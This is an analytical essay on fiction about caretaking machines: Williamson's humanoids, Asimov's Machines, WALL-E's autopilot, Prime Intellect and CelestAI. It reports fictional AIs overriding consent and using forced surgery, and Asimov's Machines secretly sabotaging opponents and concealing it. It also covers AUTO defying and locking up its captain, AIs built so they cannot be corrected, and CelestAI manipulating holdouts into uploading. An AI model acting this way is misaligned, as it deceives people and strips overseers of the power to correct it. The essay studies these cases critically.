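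| What the machine does | Counting injury only | Counting injury and frustration | Counting all pleasure and pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets him work | −0.1 | −0.1 | +9.9 |
| Forbids the work | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Forbids the work and operates | 0 | 0 | +10 |

The last column is worrying because this machine weighs safety against enjoyment, counts Underhill's enjoyment in full, and still prefers to operate, by 0.1. Surgery would make him just as content without the risk of using a hammer. So getting the humanoids to weigh benefits against risks would not be enough if they measured benefits by how people feel.

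One way to object to the operation is to judge it by what Underhill wants beforehand, and he is terrified of it. That rule needs care, because people's wants also change in ordinary ways. Underhill's daughter, Gay, takes music lessons, which will presumably change what she enjoys, and nobody thinks this wrongs her. But she can argue with her teacher or lose interest, while Sledge can do neither with the humanoids' surgeons. Another objection is that mending the door has some value besides the pleasure of it. A hedonist can't accept this, but many people who recoil from the story probably do.

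Changing people is also easier than giving them what they want, since their wants conflict. Aurora wants to rent out the garage apartment, while Underhill would rather leave it empty than watch her make beds for strangers. They can't both have their way, but a small change to either person's wishes would settle the matter. Such conflicts are common in a town of thousands, whereas operating on one person doesn't interfere with operating on another. Later writers described wish-granting machines that face the same problem.

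The humanoids in the sequel use surgery and a drug called euphoride, which reduces people to a childlike contentment. When the hero's wife complains of boredom in the palatial house the humanoids have built, they give her euphoride rather than find her something interesting to do, which would have taken more trouble and probably involved some risk.

Adaptive preferences don't explain Underhill's last speech. He pretends to like his life because he knows what happens to people who don't. In a survey, almost everyone living under the humanoids would report being happy, and their answers wouldn't show who had had the operation and who was afraid of it.

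### The bomb and the crib

In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson said he wrote the story just after the Second World War, when science fiction writers had begun to brood about the atomic bomb. He was thinking of technologies built with the best intentions that turn out disastrously. The story also grew out of an unfinished one about an astronaut whose robot companion could stand any gravity or temperature. Looking at that draft made him feel how inferior people are to machines in many ways. He wrote in his notes that the perfect machine "would prove to be perfectly destructive".

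Much later he found another source in his childhood. He spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of northern Mexico, in a house with curtains for doors. His mother was afraid of scorpions, mountain lions, bears and kidnappers. His father built a crib, and his mother apparently kept him in it too long, when he needed to crawl. He remembered feeling trapped by people he "couldn't hate because I loved them", and believed this had given him a lasting distrust of benevolent protection.

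The crib explanation calls for caution because Williamson had spent two years in psychoanalysis before he wrote the story, and he told McCaffery that Freud's theories could help explain almost any piece of literature. He is also unlikely to have remembered much from before the age of three. But the crib fits the story better than the bomb does, since the humanoids, unlike a bomb, are built to look after people. The bomb does fit Sledge's earlier career, in which his discovery destroys a planet and he builds the humanoids to make amends.

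The crib also makes the mother's side of the argument easier to see. There really were scorpions on the mud floor, and a baby can't weigh the risks for himself. She was probably right to use the crib at first. Her mistake was to keep using it after her son's growing need to crawl had come to outweigh the danger. The humanoids' care, like Tocqueville's mild despotism, makes no allowance for people growing up.

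Williamson's account of how he worked is slight evidence against the idea that the needs of plot explain the horror. He said that he always began with an abstract theme and then built characters and events to carry it, so his belief about perfect machines came before the character of Underhill. But he also said that fiction nearly always needs conflict, and that the best fiction sets individuals against their society. That gave him good reason to like the humanoids, because they give the hero a society to fight that controls everything he does. He may have sincerely held his belief about perfect machines and also found it useful for creating conflict.

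Williamson thought that people had become too gloomy about technology since the 1930s, and that total freedom could be as destructive as total control. Some of his admirers have drawn stronger conclusions. *The Humanoids* (Monsen, 2007), a review in the Libertarian Futurist Society's newsletter, compares the robots' care with seat belt laws and dietary laws. The society later put *With Folded Hands* in its Hall of Fame. McCaffery also mentioned seat belts, and Williamson agreed that the humanoids could stand for any protection that becomes constrictive.

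Seat belt laws aren't a very good comparison. A seat belt makes the driver slightly less comfortable and prevents serious injuries, so a lawmaker who weighs both effects can require one and still let people drive, whereas the humanoids abolish driving. The objection that adults should decide such things for themselves applies to any paternalism, and nobody needs the humanoids to make it.

### Campbell's sequel

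Campbell had no part in writing *With Folded Hands*, but after buying it he suggested that Williamson look into the work of Joseph Rhine, a Duke University researcher trying to demonstrate telepathy and other psychic powers. Campbell wondered whether people might develop such powers. In *Doorway Into Time*, an anthology that includes Williamson's story, Moskowitz (1966) lists strange mental powers among Campbell's favourite themes and says he fed ideas to his writers and demanded elaborate rewrites. Campbell also paid better than most editors, so "pleasing Campbell was good business". Williamson read a couple of Rhine's books and was half persuaded for a few days.

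*Astounding* ran the sequel in three parts in 1948 as *... And Searching Mind*, a title that completes the first story's. Simon and Schuster published it as *The Humanoids* in 1949. It takes place about ninety years later on another planet, where the physicist Clay Forester runs a secret weapons project because his world expects to go to war with its neighbours. The humanoids arrive and promise to end all wars. They also stop his research, because it is dangerous, and forbid tobacco, alcohol, unsupervised sex and driving.

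In the sequel, the humanoids have a better case than they do in Two Rivers. Forester was preparing for a war that might have killed millions, and the same kind of science had already wiped out most of the people on Wing IV. Readers who would readily accept a tiny risk of injury to keep doing carpentry may find this choice harder. But preventing war doesn't require taking away anybody's cigarettes, and Williamson's only explanation for why the humanoids must do both is that the Prime Directive covers both.

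A band of outcasts with psychic powers recruits Forester for a plan to travel to Wing IV and add a clause to the directive. The clause, which Monsen quotes, would let the humanoids serve or defend a man only at his own command and forbid them to restrain anyone against his will.

This is very nearly the method of difference, with coercion as the feature to remove. The new clause would give Underhill his hammer back and stop the surgeons. But it goes too far, because humanoids that may never restrain anyone against his will can't stop a murderer or a man about to launch a weapon, and Sledge built them to prevent another war. A narrower clause would let them restrain people only to protect others, which is roughly the limit John Stuart Mill set on society's power over individuals. One humanoid comes close to this rule when it tells Underhill that they can't injure anybody, "unless to prevent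 greater injury to another". The narrower clause would also have to deal with children, who can't give sensible commands.

Neither version would save Underhill's business, because the humanoids would still work for nothing for anyone who asked.

In the novel, Frank Ironsmith, a mathematician who works with Forester, already has the freedom that the rebels want. He accepts the humanoids calmly, and they place none of their usual restrictions on him. Perhaps they guard only people who are a danger to themselves or others, and Ironsmith isn't one. But he also agrees with the humanoids and helps them against the rebels, so his case doesn't show whether he would keep that freedom if he seriously disagreed with them. He has little more liberty than Forester if he would lose it, though he notices the lack less because he agrees with them.

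The rebels do not defeat the humanoids at the end of the novel, although some accounts report that they do, using their psychic powers. Forester fails in several attempts to destroy the humanoids' new brain, which Ironsmith has helped them build, and learns that his own new powers won't work for destructive purposes. The humanoids then treat his mind by force, and he wakes thirty years later feeling cured and seeing no reason to resist. One of the rebels, a girl who can travel anywhere by thought, is leaving to choose planets in the Andromeda galaxy for people and humanoids to settle.

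The interview with Williamson shows how the confusion could have arisen. When McCaffery asked whether Campbell had inspired him to have psychic powers defeat the robots, Williamson said yes, but added that he had meant the humanoids to learn the powers themselves and use them to brainwash everybody. He intended the ending as a tragedy, told from the viewpoint of people "brainwashed into thinking they were happy", but thought it had come out ambiguous and unsatisfactory. He said that about fifty newspapers reviewed the book and no two reviewers read the ending the same way. Monsen, who admired the novel, also found it ambiguous at the end.

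The humanoids have plainly won, but it is unclear whether to believe Forester, who now thinks his old hostility was a kind of illness. He might be right, since he was an exhausted, angry man with a planet-killing weapon. His own judgment can't settle the question, because the humanoids have changed that too, and readers can only compare it with what they remember of him from before.

### Asimov's gentler machines

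Asimov published "The Evitable Conflict" in *Astounding* in 1950, three years after Williamson's story and under the same editor. In it, four great computers called the Machines plan the world's economy. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed small failures. A steel company has produced too much, a canal in Mexico is behind schedule, and a food plant in China has had to lay people off. He suspects that members of an anti-Machine movement are deliberately ignoring the Machines' instructions, and he wants to outlaw the movement.

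The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that he needn't bother, because the Machines already know. They have expanded the First Law to protect humanity as a whole, and humanity would suffer if opponents in business and government destroyed the Machines. So they arrange small errors that cost those people their influence. They do no more damage than they have to, and the people they remove generally find other jobs. They keep this secret because the knowledge would hurt human pride.

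"How horrible!" says Byerley. "Perhaps how wonderful!" says Calvin, and Asimov lets her win the argument. She points out that people have always been at the mercy of economic forces they didn't understand. Now the Machines understand those forces, and war is avoidable. She admits that only the Machines know where they are leading humanity, which might be towards a simple farming life with fewer people.

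Asimov's Machines and Williamson's humanoids both override people for their own good, and both may do a small harm to prevent a larger one. The Machines are worse in one way, since the humanoids at least tell Underhill what they are doing. Yet few readers find Asimov's story as frightening as Williamson's. Tocqueville's distinction between great and small matters may explain why. The Machines interfere with a few executives and leave everyone else's daily life alone, while the humanoids interfere in every kitchen and workshop.

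The comparison can't prove much, because the stories differ in more than one way. Asimov's is a conversation in an office and never shows anyone's daily life under the Machines, whereas Williamson's shows Underhill's life at home. If Asimov had written about a canal engineer who loses his job and can't find out why, his readers might have sided with Byerley.

The Machines are also less safe from Williamson's problem than they look. They keep secrets because they count hurt feelings as harm, and the humanoids forbid sad novels for a similar reason. Asimov had already shown where that could lead in "Liar!" (1941), which Moskowitz reprints alongside *With Folded Hands*. A robot in that story reads minds, knows what will hurt people, and tells them whatever they want to hear. It assures Calvin that a colleague loves her. When she finds out that he doesn't, she drives it mad with a dilemma it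 can't resolve. The robot could only change what people believed, but surgery like the humanoids' would have given it a more reliable way to keep them from being hurt.

### Would better machines be so crude?

Many readers will feel that this is unfair to intelligent machines. A machine clever enough to run several planets should understand that a man can use a hammer safely. If the humanoids can't understand that, perhaps Williamson has only shown that stupid machines are dangerous.

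The humanoids understand people well. Their booklet appeals to tired housewives and typists so effectively that Underhill, who sells a rival product, sighs over it. They know that his bank will abandon him once it has the humanoids' money, and that a free trial will make most people want to sign. They must also know that he likes carpentry, because they watch everything he does, but they have no instruction to care about it. More intelligence would help them carry out the Prime Directive more thoroughly, for instance by finding dangers in activities they still consider harmless.

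So the objection has to rest on what "benevolent" means. The humanoids are benevolent if the word means aiming to keep people safe and content, but not if it means giving weight to what people themselves care about. A machine that was benevolent in the second sense would indeed behave better, but that is true by definition and offers little reassurance. Sledge also thought he was building benevolent machines. He was brilliant and sincere, he had just seen what people do to each other when nobody stops them, and the directive he wrote sounds appealing. He made one mistake about what to put in the directive and another in making it impossible to correct, and the second did more to doom Two Rivers. AI researchers have since proposed designs meant to avoid both mistakes.

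If somebody did build improved humanoids and they came to Two Rivers, they would weigh benefits against risks, never operate on the unwilling, accept refusals and leave when asked. Most of the horror would disappear. The Underhills would be better off in many ways, because their life before the humanoids was not very good. Underhill had dreamed as a boy of building nuclear power plants and studied engineering, but he gave it up when he married Aurora and had to take over her alcoholic father's failing agency. Money worries have made her sharp with him. Improved humanoids would clear the debts and pay for Gay's lessons, and nobody in the family would miss the agency much.

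They would miss other things. The screen on the kitchen door needed mending, and Underhill mended it. An attentive humanoid would have done it before he got home. He could still build a birdhouse, a hobby plenty of people enjoy, but he may have liked the repair partly because the door was sagging and his family used it.

Aurora loses more than he does. She saw Sledge collapse in the street, drove him to a doctor, paid for his heart medicine although her husband had little money, and gave him somewhere to live. Underhill complained about her lodgers, but he returned the rent when Sledge tried to pay it with the last of his money. If the town had been full of improved humanoids, one would have caught Sledge before he hit the pavement. He would have had better treatment than Dr. Winters could give him, and Aurora would probably never have met him.

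## WALL-E (2008): comfort without the need to grow up

The passengers in *WALL-E* live somewhat as the Underhills would under improved humanoids, comfortable and free but with little to do that anyone needs. Nobody operates on them or bans their hobbies, they are never short of company, and their machines have looked after them for 700 years without breaking down. Even so, few viewers seem to want them to stay where they are.

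### Life aboard the Axiom

By the early twenty-second century, rubbish has covered the Earth. A company called Buy n Large, which runs the shops, the banks and apparently the government, sends everyone into space on cruise ships for a planned five years while robots clean up. The clean-up fails. Seven centuries later one of the robots, WALL-E, is still stacking cubes of rubbish in an empty city, where he collects trinkets and finds a small plant. EVE, a probe sent to look for signs of life, takes the plant back to a ship called the Axiom, and WALL-E, who has fallen in love with her, clings to the outside of her rocket.

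On the Axiom, hovering chairs carry the passengers along lines of light on the floor. Each passenger has a screen a few inches from his face and drinks his meals from a large cup. Two men discuss by video what to do with their day, though their chairs float side by side. One suggests hitting virtual golf balls into space. The other did that yesterday and wants to do "something", but he doesn't know what. When the ship's computer announces that blue is the new red, people press a button and their suits turn blue. Ralph Eggleston, the production designer, told Pixar that he gave the ship artificial, planned colours because the passengers "don't have to think".

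The ship's care is imperfect. A passenger named John leans out of his chair to hand WALL-E an empty cup, falls, and can't get up. Two robots tell him to stay where he is until another robot comes. The other passengers glide past without noticing, but WALL-E picks him up. Sci-fi Interfaces' *The Hover Chair*, a critique of the chair's design, points out that the ship can't help even its fitter passengers without starting its emergency routine.

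John is friendly about it, like nearly everyone on the ship. None of the passengers can walk, but they don't seem to mind, and their complaints are small. Mary, who becomes John's sweetheart, grumbles to a friend that all her holographic dates have been disasters.

### The company, the passengers and the autopilot

Gammie (2025) notes in *A Labor of Love* that most public and academic discussion of the film concentrates on Buy n Large. The company deserves criticism, since it helped to bury the Earth in rubbish, advertised its ship, the Axiom, as a place where nobody needed to walk, and has a nursery robot that teaches toddlers that B is for Buy n Large, "your very best friend". But nobody on the Axiom seems to earn or pay for anything, so the company is probably no longer making a profit from them. The ship is therefore a better picture of total machine care than of a consumer society.

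Much of how the passengers live comes from habit, since no rule keeps them in their chairs. The ship has a swimming pool, which Mary notices only after WALL-E accidentally breaks her screen. She later switches off John's screen to show him WALL-E and EVE flying among the stars. Mary's and John's hands touch, and they spend the evening in the pool. When a lifeguard robot tells them not to splash, they splash it until it shorts out, and nothing happens to them.

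The ship's autopilot, AUTO, is a steering wheel with a single red eye. In 2110 the head of Buy n Large sent the autopilots a secret message saying that the clean-up had failed, that the Earth could no longer support life, and that it would be "easier" if everyone stayed in space. He ordered them to take control of everything and never return to Earth. So when EVE brings back a plant, AUTO has another robot steal it. When the captain orders AUTO to explain itself, it plays him the message. The captain holds up the plant as proof that the message is out of date, but AUTO calls this "irrelevant" and locks him in his cabin.

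The order never to return to Earth was reasonable in 2110, when the air was toxic, but it should have applied only until plants could grow again. Sledge made a similar mistake when he gave the humanoids no way to take correction. Unlike them, AUTO has an off switch, but after generations of sitting, people can barely use it. The switch is high up, and the captain has to stand to reach it, apparently for the first time in his life.

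AUTO's secret order may explain little about why the passengers became helpless. The captain says that no probe has ever come back with a plant. If he is right, the Axiom would have stayed in space for those 700 years even without the order, and the passengers would have become just as helpless. AUTO could have hidden earlier plants, but nothing in the film suggests it.

### Surviving and living

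According to Spiegel's *'WALL-E' Was One Of Pixar's Biggest Gambles*, Andrew Stanton, who directed and co-wrote the film, wanted a captain who had never faced a challenge but was open to learning. The captain's one real task is the morning announcements. He oversleeps, finds that it is half past twelve, and turns the ship's artificial sun back to dawn so that he can still make them. It is the 700th anniversary of a cruise that was meant to last five years. He starts to say that their forefathers would be proud to see everyone aboard still doing exactly what they had done, but loses heart halfway through.

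The captain is bored, but he doesn't yet want to go to Earth. When the plant goes missing and AUTO tells him the trip is off, he is relieved that things can go back to normal. He changes his mind in stages, starting when WALL-E shakes his hand and leaves dirt in it. He asks the computer what the dirt is, and by bedtime he is reading about oceans, farms and dancing. This could have remained a hobby, and the ship's computer could have supplied him with material for years.

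Then EVE recovers the plant and brings it to the captain, and he watches her recordings of the Earth. It is brown and covered in rubbish, nothing like the pictures he has seen, and he slumps in his chair. A song from the musical *Hello, Dolly!* on the recording cheers him a little. He notices the plant is wilting, waters it, and tells it that it only needed someone to look after it. He looks at his globe and decides they have to go back.

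The captain makes up his mind after he learns that the Earth is in bad condition, and partly for that reason. In their argument, quoted in IMDb's *WALL·E*, he tells AUTO that the Earth is their home and it is in trouble. He says he can't just sit there and do nothing, which is all that anyone on the ship has ever done. AUTO answers that he will survive on the Axiom. "I don't want to survive," says the captain. "I want to live."

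The line is stirring but weak as an argument. The passengers already have much more than survival, including friends and constant entertainment, and the captain never says what living would add. Judging by what moves him, he means doing something that makes a difference, especially looking after something that needs him. His trouble is that the Axiom doesn't need people, and the Earth appeals to him because it does.

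Stanton sees the point of living differently. He told WORLD, a Christian magazine, that it lies in relationships with God and other people, and that he wanted to show how routines and habits distract us from them. He gave Christianity Today the film's theme as "irrational love defeats life's programming". On this view the passengers suffer mainly from isolation, which John and Mary overcome without leaving the ship. The captain's complaint would remain, because two people could be in love on the Axiom and still have nothing to do that a machine wasn't already doing.

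### From jelly to big babies

Stanton started with the robot and added the passengers later. In 1994 he and his colleagues imagined that humanity had left Earth and forgotten to turn off the last robot. He thought this was the loneliest character he had ever heard of, and later decided that the story should be about love, as the opposite of loneliness. The robot needed a job that a small child could understand without dialogue, so Stanton chose picking up rubbish. He told Groucho Reviews' *Andrew Stanton* (2008) that he then worked backwards to what would create so much rubbish, and decided that people had bought too much stuff. In other interviews he said the passengers were there to "amplify" the love story, by caring less about living than the two machines did.

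In an early version of the film, the humans were much stranger. Stanton said in CinemaBlend's *WALL-E's Andrew Stanton* that an adviser to NASA had told him astronauts on long journeys could lose bone unless the ship simulated gravity just right. People in the field had argued that a crew might end up as "a big blob". So Stanton made his humans into wobbling blobs of jelly who no longer knew they were human. The film-makers called them Gels and videotaped moulds of jelly to see how they shook, according to a DVD featurette quoted in *Fat Bodies/Thin Critique* (2013), an essay about how films and scholars treat fat. But they found the Gels hard to relate to, and gave them ears, noses, legs and stubby fingers. Stanton said the first version was so bizarre that he had to pull back, and that he didn't want the humans to be off-putting or offensive.

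Director Andrew Stanton eventually made the film's humans what he called big babies. He told WORLD that he drew them this way because "there was no reason for them to grow up anymore", and that he was not commenting on obesity.

This history gives the plot explanation some support. Stanton needed passengers who ignored each other so that the robots' devotion would stand out, and comfort alone would not have provided that contrast. Changing the passengers from jelly to big babies also let them recover, because a blob that has forgotten it was ever human couldn't get to its feet in time for the ending. Stanton told CinemaBlend that people don't get lost bone back, yet the captain is walking within moments of first standing up. The film makes recovery easy because audiences would enjoy it, so it isn't evidence of whether real people would recover.

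Stanton also called the babies an example of neoteny, the retention of juvenile features into adulthood, a term he learned from the musician Peter Gabriel. In his version, people stop being born with the body parts they don't use. But 700 years is fewer than thirty generations, and Wells allowed 800,000 years for his Eloi. A childhood spent in a chair would explain the passengers' legs better, and it would mean that their children could learn to walk normally.

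Still, he was asking a serious question about what would happen if all your needs were taken care of and you had nothing to fill your time but "a perpetual vacation". He guessed that people would stay children, and he could be right even though he made the guess for the sake of a story. But calling them babies assumes part of the answer. We would pity a baby who never grew up because we know what adults can do, and much of what adults do matters because somebody needs it. If machines will always meet everyone's needs, it isn't obvious that people who never grow up have missed the same thing. Tocqueville's phrase "perpetual childhood" has the same weakness.

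### The end credits

Back on Earth, the captain shows some children how to plant a seedling, and promises them vegetable plants and pizza plants. The credits continue the story in pictures. All The Tropes' *WALL E* describes how the pictures' style moves from cave paintings and hieroglyphics to imitations of Seurat and Van Gogh, as people relearn the skills they lost on the Axiom. Robots help them farm and build. In Forster's story, Kuno hoped that nobody would ever restart the Machine, but Stanton's passengers shut off only the autopilot and keep the other robots.

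This is a more attractive remedy than Kuno's, and it fits Jonsson's view that human beings have always depended on their tools. But the pictures don't show how people and robots divide the work. A robot that can help dig a well can probably dig it alone, and faster, which is presumably how machines took over the chores. People who want to keep digging will have to turn down help that is always available. The credits end with figures like those in early computer games, and All The Tropes raises the possibility that people have rediscovered computers and are heading down the same path again, though it may only be a joke.

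### Fat bodies and toy robots

In Slate's *Fat-E*, Daniel Engber objected that the film uses fat bodies to stand for a greedy civilisation that has wrecked its planet. He argued that the comparison works only for people who already think of fat people as weak-willed, lazy and stupid, and he found all three traits in the passengers. He added that genes account for as much as 80 per cent of the variation in weight, and that obesity in America is most common among the poor, who consume less than slim, rich people.

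The environmental magazine Grist replied that the 80 per cent figure applies to people who live in the same environment, and that genes can't explain why obesity has risen so fast in a few decades. This is a good answer on the genetics. On the Axiom, where everybody has the same chair and cups, genes might explain nearly all the differences in size between passengers, even if the chairs and cups were the reason they are all large.

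But Engber's main complaint is that a person's size is poor evidence of her character or her society's, which would be true even if sitting in chairs, rather than genetics, made everyone fat. Stanton's denial doesn't settle the matter either, because audiences respond to what is on the screen. Slate's own reviewer, whom Engber quotes, saw "obese, infantile consumers" and took them for Americans.

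If Engber is right, some of viewers' unease about the Axiom is only distaste for fat people and is not evidence about the value of agency. One could test this by imagining that a daily pill kept the passengers slim and muscular in their chairs. I suspect many viewers would then find the ship much less disturbing.

Other critics objected to who was selling the message. *WALL-E* grossed more than half a billion dollars, and Disney, which owns Pixar, sold toy versions of its robots. Nylon quotes Shannen Coffin's sarcastic remark that it was nice to see the two companies make "mega-millions" by telling people how greedy they are. Nylon replies that the message is important even if the messenger is ironic, which seems fair, since hypocrites are often right.

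Maria Bose makes a subtler criticism, which Booker's essay *WALL-E* summarises. She reads Buy n Large as the old, irresponsible kind of corporation and Pixar as the new, responsible kind, whose lovable high-tech robot saves the world. On this reading, the audience learns to prefer better brands rather than to buy less. The plot partly supports her, because the passengers get home by flicking a switch, and nobody has to give up shopping or regulate a company. Stanton would say that he had no such lesson in mind and only needed a source of rubbish. Her criticism also applies more to the film's pollution than to its machine care, since life on the Axiom would raise the same questions if a charity had built the ship.

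### Whether the passengers were better off before

In *The Humans of ‘WALL-E’ Were Probably Better Off Without Him*, Negroni (2015) points out that the passengers are polite, have friends and romances, and seem to suffer no crime, poverty or hunger. The portraits of past captains suggest that people live well beyond a hundred. "It's utopia, but we think it sucks because the people aren't skinny," he writes, though he says he isn't convinced either way.

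Much of Negroni's evidence for the passengers' kindness comes from after WALL-E has disturbed them. Before that, they float past John while he lies on the floor. They can't see him, so this isn't cruelty, but good manners are also easy when nobody has to wait for anything or share it. When the ship tilts near the end, John and Mary let go of their chairs to catch some sliding toddlers. They still have courage, though life on the Axiom had never required it. Negroni himself recognizes that Stanton made the passengers so pleasant because nobody would have cared about rescuing spoiled, insufferable ones. Their good nature is therefore weak evidence that such a ship would produce good people.

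He is more convincing when he asks whether everyone wants to "live" or only the captain does. The captain has just overthrown a guardian, but he then decides for the passengers without consulting them. He presses a button, their chairs carry them out of bed to the main deck, and the ship leaves for Earth ten seconds after its detector has checked the plant. The passengers cheer him on and help to pass the plant to EVE, but he has seen her recordings of the Earth and they have not.

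The captain also takes the passengers somewhere dangerous. Earth has violent sandstorms and towers of rubbish, and the people who will farm it can barely walk. Some of them would surely die of hunger or injuries they would never have suffered on the Axiom. The credits leave out those deaths, but anyone comparing the two lives should count them. The captain might still be right to go, but he would owe the passengers an explanation first.

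### An Axiom that anyone can leave

Suppose the head of Buy n Large never sent his secret order. The crew tells everyone what each probe has found, and a shuttle takes anyone who is curious down to Earth and brings back anyone who wants to return. There would be no deceit or coercion, but an ordinary day on the ship would be much the same, because the order made no difference until a plant turned up.

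The passengers' isolation would be easy to reduce. It took only a broken screen to end Mary's, and she then drew John out of his. During their evening in the pool, the machines still provide everything they need, but their screens are off, and the scene is one of the happiest in the film.

Their upbringing is a bigger obstacle. Someone who has spent her childhood in a chair, learning the alphabet from a company's robot, might never think of taking the shuttle, and her contentment could be an adaptive preference. If she did take it, she would be unable to walk when she arrived. To be free to leave, she would need strong legs and some idea of what there is to leave for. The machines could provide both. The ship already has a jogging track, and its computer answers all the captain's questions about the Earth, but only when he asks. A ship that took children running and told them about oceans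 would still be looking after them completely, without leaving them weak or ignorant.

On this better Axiom, the captain is fit, well informed, popular and free to leave, and every morning he announces that the weather is 72 degrees and sunny, as it always is. Some people would enjoy his job, though enjoying it may or may not be enough. He would probably still be restless, and leaving on the shuttle might not help. He was useful on Earth only because Buy n Large's clean-up had failed. If the other WALL-E robots had finished the work, he would have found a green planet that machines were already farming, and he would have been no more use there than on the ship.

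## Machines that grant wishes: Prime Intellect, Friendship Is Optimal and the Culture

On the improved Axiom, the captain can have nearly anything he asks for, but he has no necessary work to do. The machines in three other works provide about as much. Roger Williams, an American programmer, wrote the novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and put it online in 2002. *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012) is My Little Pony fan fiction written under the name Iceman. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks set a series of novels in the Culture, a vast civilisation whose machines look after everyone, and he presents it as a good place to live.

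### The patient in room 108

Lawrence, the programmer in Williams's novel, builds computers that follow Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, and he refuses to make versions without the Laws for the army. The largest is Prime Intellect. After a man fires a rifle at Lawrence in a television studio, Prime Intellect will no longer appear beside him in public. When Lawrence threatens to order it to, it says it can't obey. He is annoyed but also proud, because the Laws put protecting people before obeying them.

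Then Prime Intellect discovers how to move and rearrange matter at a distance. Lawrence sees the danger and tries to add three rules about consent. The first forbids it to alter a person without permission, and the second forbids it to read people's minds in order to predict them. Prime Intellect accepts both, but treats breaking either as less serious than causing a death. It rejects the third, which would forbid it to use technology on a person's surroundings without permission, because of something it is already doing.

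Prime Intellect saves the life of Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and lies in a nearby hospital, full of tumours. Her chart says that she tolerates huge doses of morphine, but her nurse, AnneMarie, has been stealing the drug for years. Caroline lacks that tolerance, so a dose based on the chart stops her heart. Without asking her, Prime Intellect restarts it, removes the morphine molecule by molecule, which brings back her pain, and takes out the cancer. It then learns from a medical encyclopaedia that her remaining problem is old age, and that everyone else on Earth will get it too.

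The First Law forbids Prime Intellect to allow harm through inaction. This required little when all it could do was refuse to go on television, but once it is able to cure people, the law obliges it to cure everyone. Lawrence could still try to stop it with the circuit breakers in the basement, but he doesn't because he loves what he has made. Prime Intellect rids the world of nuclear weapons and later moves humanity into a simulated universe named Cyberspace, an event the characters call the Change. According to the Goodreads page for *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, it makes everyone there immortal and provides "instantly for every stated human desire".

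Prime Intellect also shuts down hundreds of worlds with alien life, in case the aliens learn to do the same to people. Lawrence calls this "a very small risk of a very great harm". His definition of a human being didn't include aliens, so Prime Intellect gives their interests no weight against that risk. He has never been able to persuade it to restart their worlds.

### Caroline's contracts

Nearly six hundred years later, Caroline is the thirty-seventh oldest person alive, which bores her because she did nothing to earn it. She is prouder of having once had rabies. She is also one of the Death Jockeys, who arrange to die violently for sport. Prime Intellect brings them back afterward.

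A Death Jockey may well beg for rescue halfway through, so she negotiates a contract with Prime Intellect beforehand. Williams explains that Prime Intellect decides whether to honour a contract by calculating a ratio for each of the Three Laws, dividing the violation that would result from acting by the violation that would result from not acting. If the ratio falls below 1, it must act. When Caroline changes her mind during a death, the ratio for the law about obedience drops to about 1.06. Overriding the contract therefore counts as roughly 6 per cent worse than ignoring her screams, and Prime Intellect lets her die. Her contracts have needed time limits since she drove AnneMarie, the nurse, out of her mind.

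Prime Intellect is much more respectful than the humanoids. It lets Caroline do something appalling to herself because she decided on it when she was calm, much as Ulysses' sailors kept him tied to the mast. But she can only choose a temporary death. She never agreed to be immortal, and a permanent death is the one thing Prime Intellect won't grant her.

In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, a commentary on his novel, Williams says that happiness is a state but life is a process. People enjoy solving even a Rubik's Cube because completing it changes them. He had known professional card counters who were bored at the table even when huge sums changed hands every hour, because they knew the total would keep rising. Winning the first million was an adventure, but winning the second was a grind. He thinks everyone in the novel is angry because they can no longer grow in a direction that interests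 them.

Gamblers who tire of blackjack can find plenty of more difficult things to do in Cyberspace, however. Lawrence lives on a small planet with a deadly sun, and anyone who wants to see him has to cross it without Prime Intellect's help. Four or five people a day have tried this for nearly two hundred years, roughly 300,000 attempts in all, and eight have reached him, all by repairing a wrecked spaceship. Caroline instead builds a canoe from the ship's parts and spends 186 days rowing and sailing it, so six centuries of perfect care have not weakened her.

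Five of the eight earlier visitors came only to see whether they could make the journey, congratulated Lawrence on an excellent puzzle, and left. Caroline has come to accuse him of murdering the aliens. She finds a tired man who admits that he made a terrible mistake and can't correct it, because Prime Intellect lets him look at its workings but not change them. The journey was very hard, and she had a serious reason for making it, but neither she nor Lawrence can affect how their world is run. This powerlessness seems closer to what is wrong with Cyberspace than a shortage of challenges.

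### What the ending does

Lawrence tells Caroline how Prime Intellect might fail. If one of its fractions is very close to 1, acting on it could push the value past 1, and the software might then loop forever. In the original machine, each processor that met the problem would have crashed, and its replacements would have crashed too, until no processors were left.

In the end they overload Prime Intellect, and it seems to break. They find themselves in an empty world, apparently mortal again, and another day of life becomes worth working for because they can't be sure of getting it. If this is what it looks like, two unhappy people have ended Cyberspace for everyone, including those who liked it. Nobody consulted the others about the Change or about undoing it.

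But Williams offers a second reading, in which Lawrence and Caroline later wake up in Cyberspace. Prime Intellect would then have been working properly all along. It would have learned that it can't rely on what people think they need, and supplied hardship because hardship keeps them happy, perhaps with some forgetting afterwards. In *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, Williams says he based his planned sequel on the premise that everybody wakes up.

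On the second reading, the couple are still under machine care at the end. They would be in something like Nozick's experience machine, with real company but a false belief that their survival depends on their work. A hedonist could approve of this, but anyone who thinks Caroline wanted to make a difference, and not merely to feel that she was making one, should find it worse than the Cyberspace she hated, where she at least knew the truth.

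### CelestAI asks first

In *Friendship Is Optimal*, the toy company Hasbro hires a games studio to make an online My Little Pony game. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written guide to stories, the studio's head, an AI expert named Hanna, builds CelestAI, an artificial version of the pony princess Celestia. She gives it one basic drive, to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies. CelestAI does this most thoroughly by uploading people to live in the game as ponies, but it may not upload anyone who hasn't consented.

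CelestAI's goal adapts to what each person values but fixes how those values are satisfied. A shy person and a show-off will presumably get different lives, but both lives will contain ponies. Someone who most wants to grow old on Earth with human hands is therefore a problem for CelestAI. It can't force them and has no reason to give up on them, so it has to get them to agree.

According to TV Tropes, the AI understands human psychology, thinks far faster than any person, and gains enough influence over the outside world to arrange events so that almost anyone, however reluctant, would agree. The site gives the AI's manipulation of a character called Lars as an example.

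One way to get people to upload is to let the alternative get worse, or make it worse. Each person who uploads leaves the holdouts a little worse off, as each signature in Two Rivers left Underhill, and the holdouts watch civilisation slowly collapse. TV Tropes' *Friendship Is Optimal* describes *Always Say No*, another writer's story in the same setting, in which society has all but gone and CelestAI employs a former soldier, Greg, to reach people who are now willing to upload.

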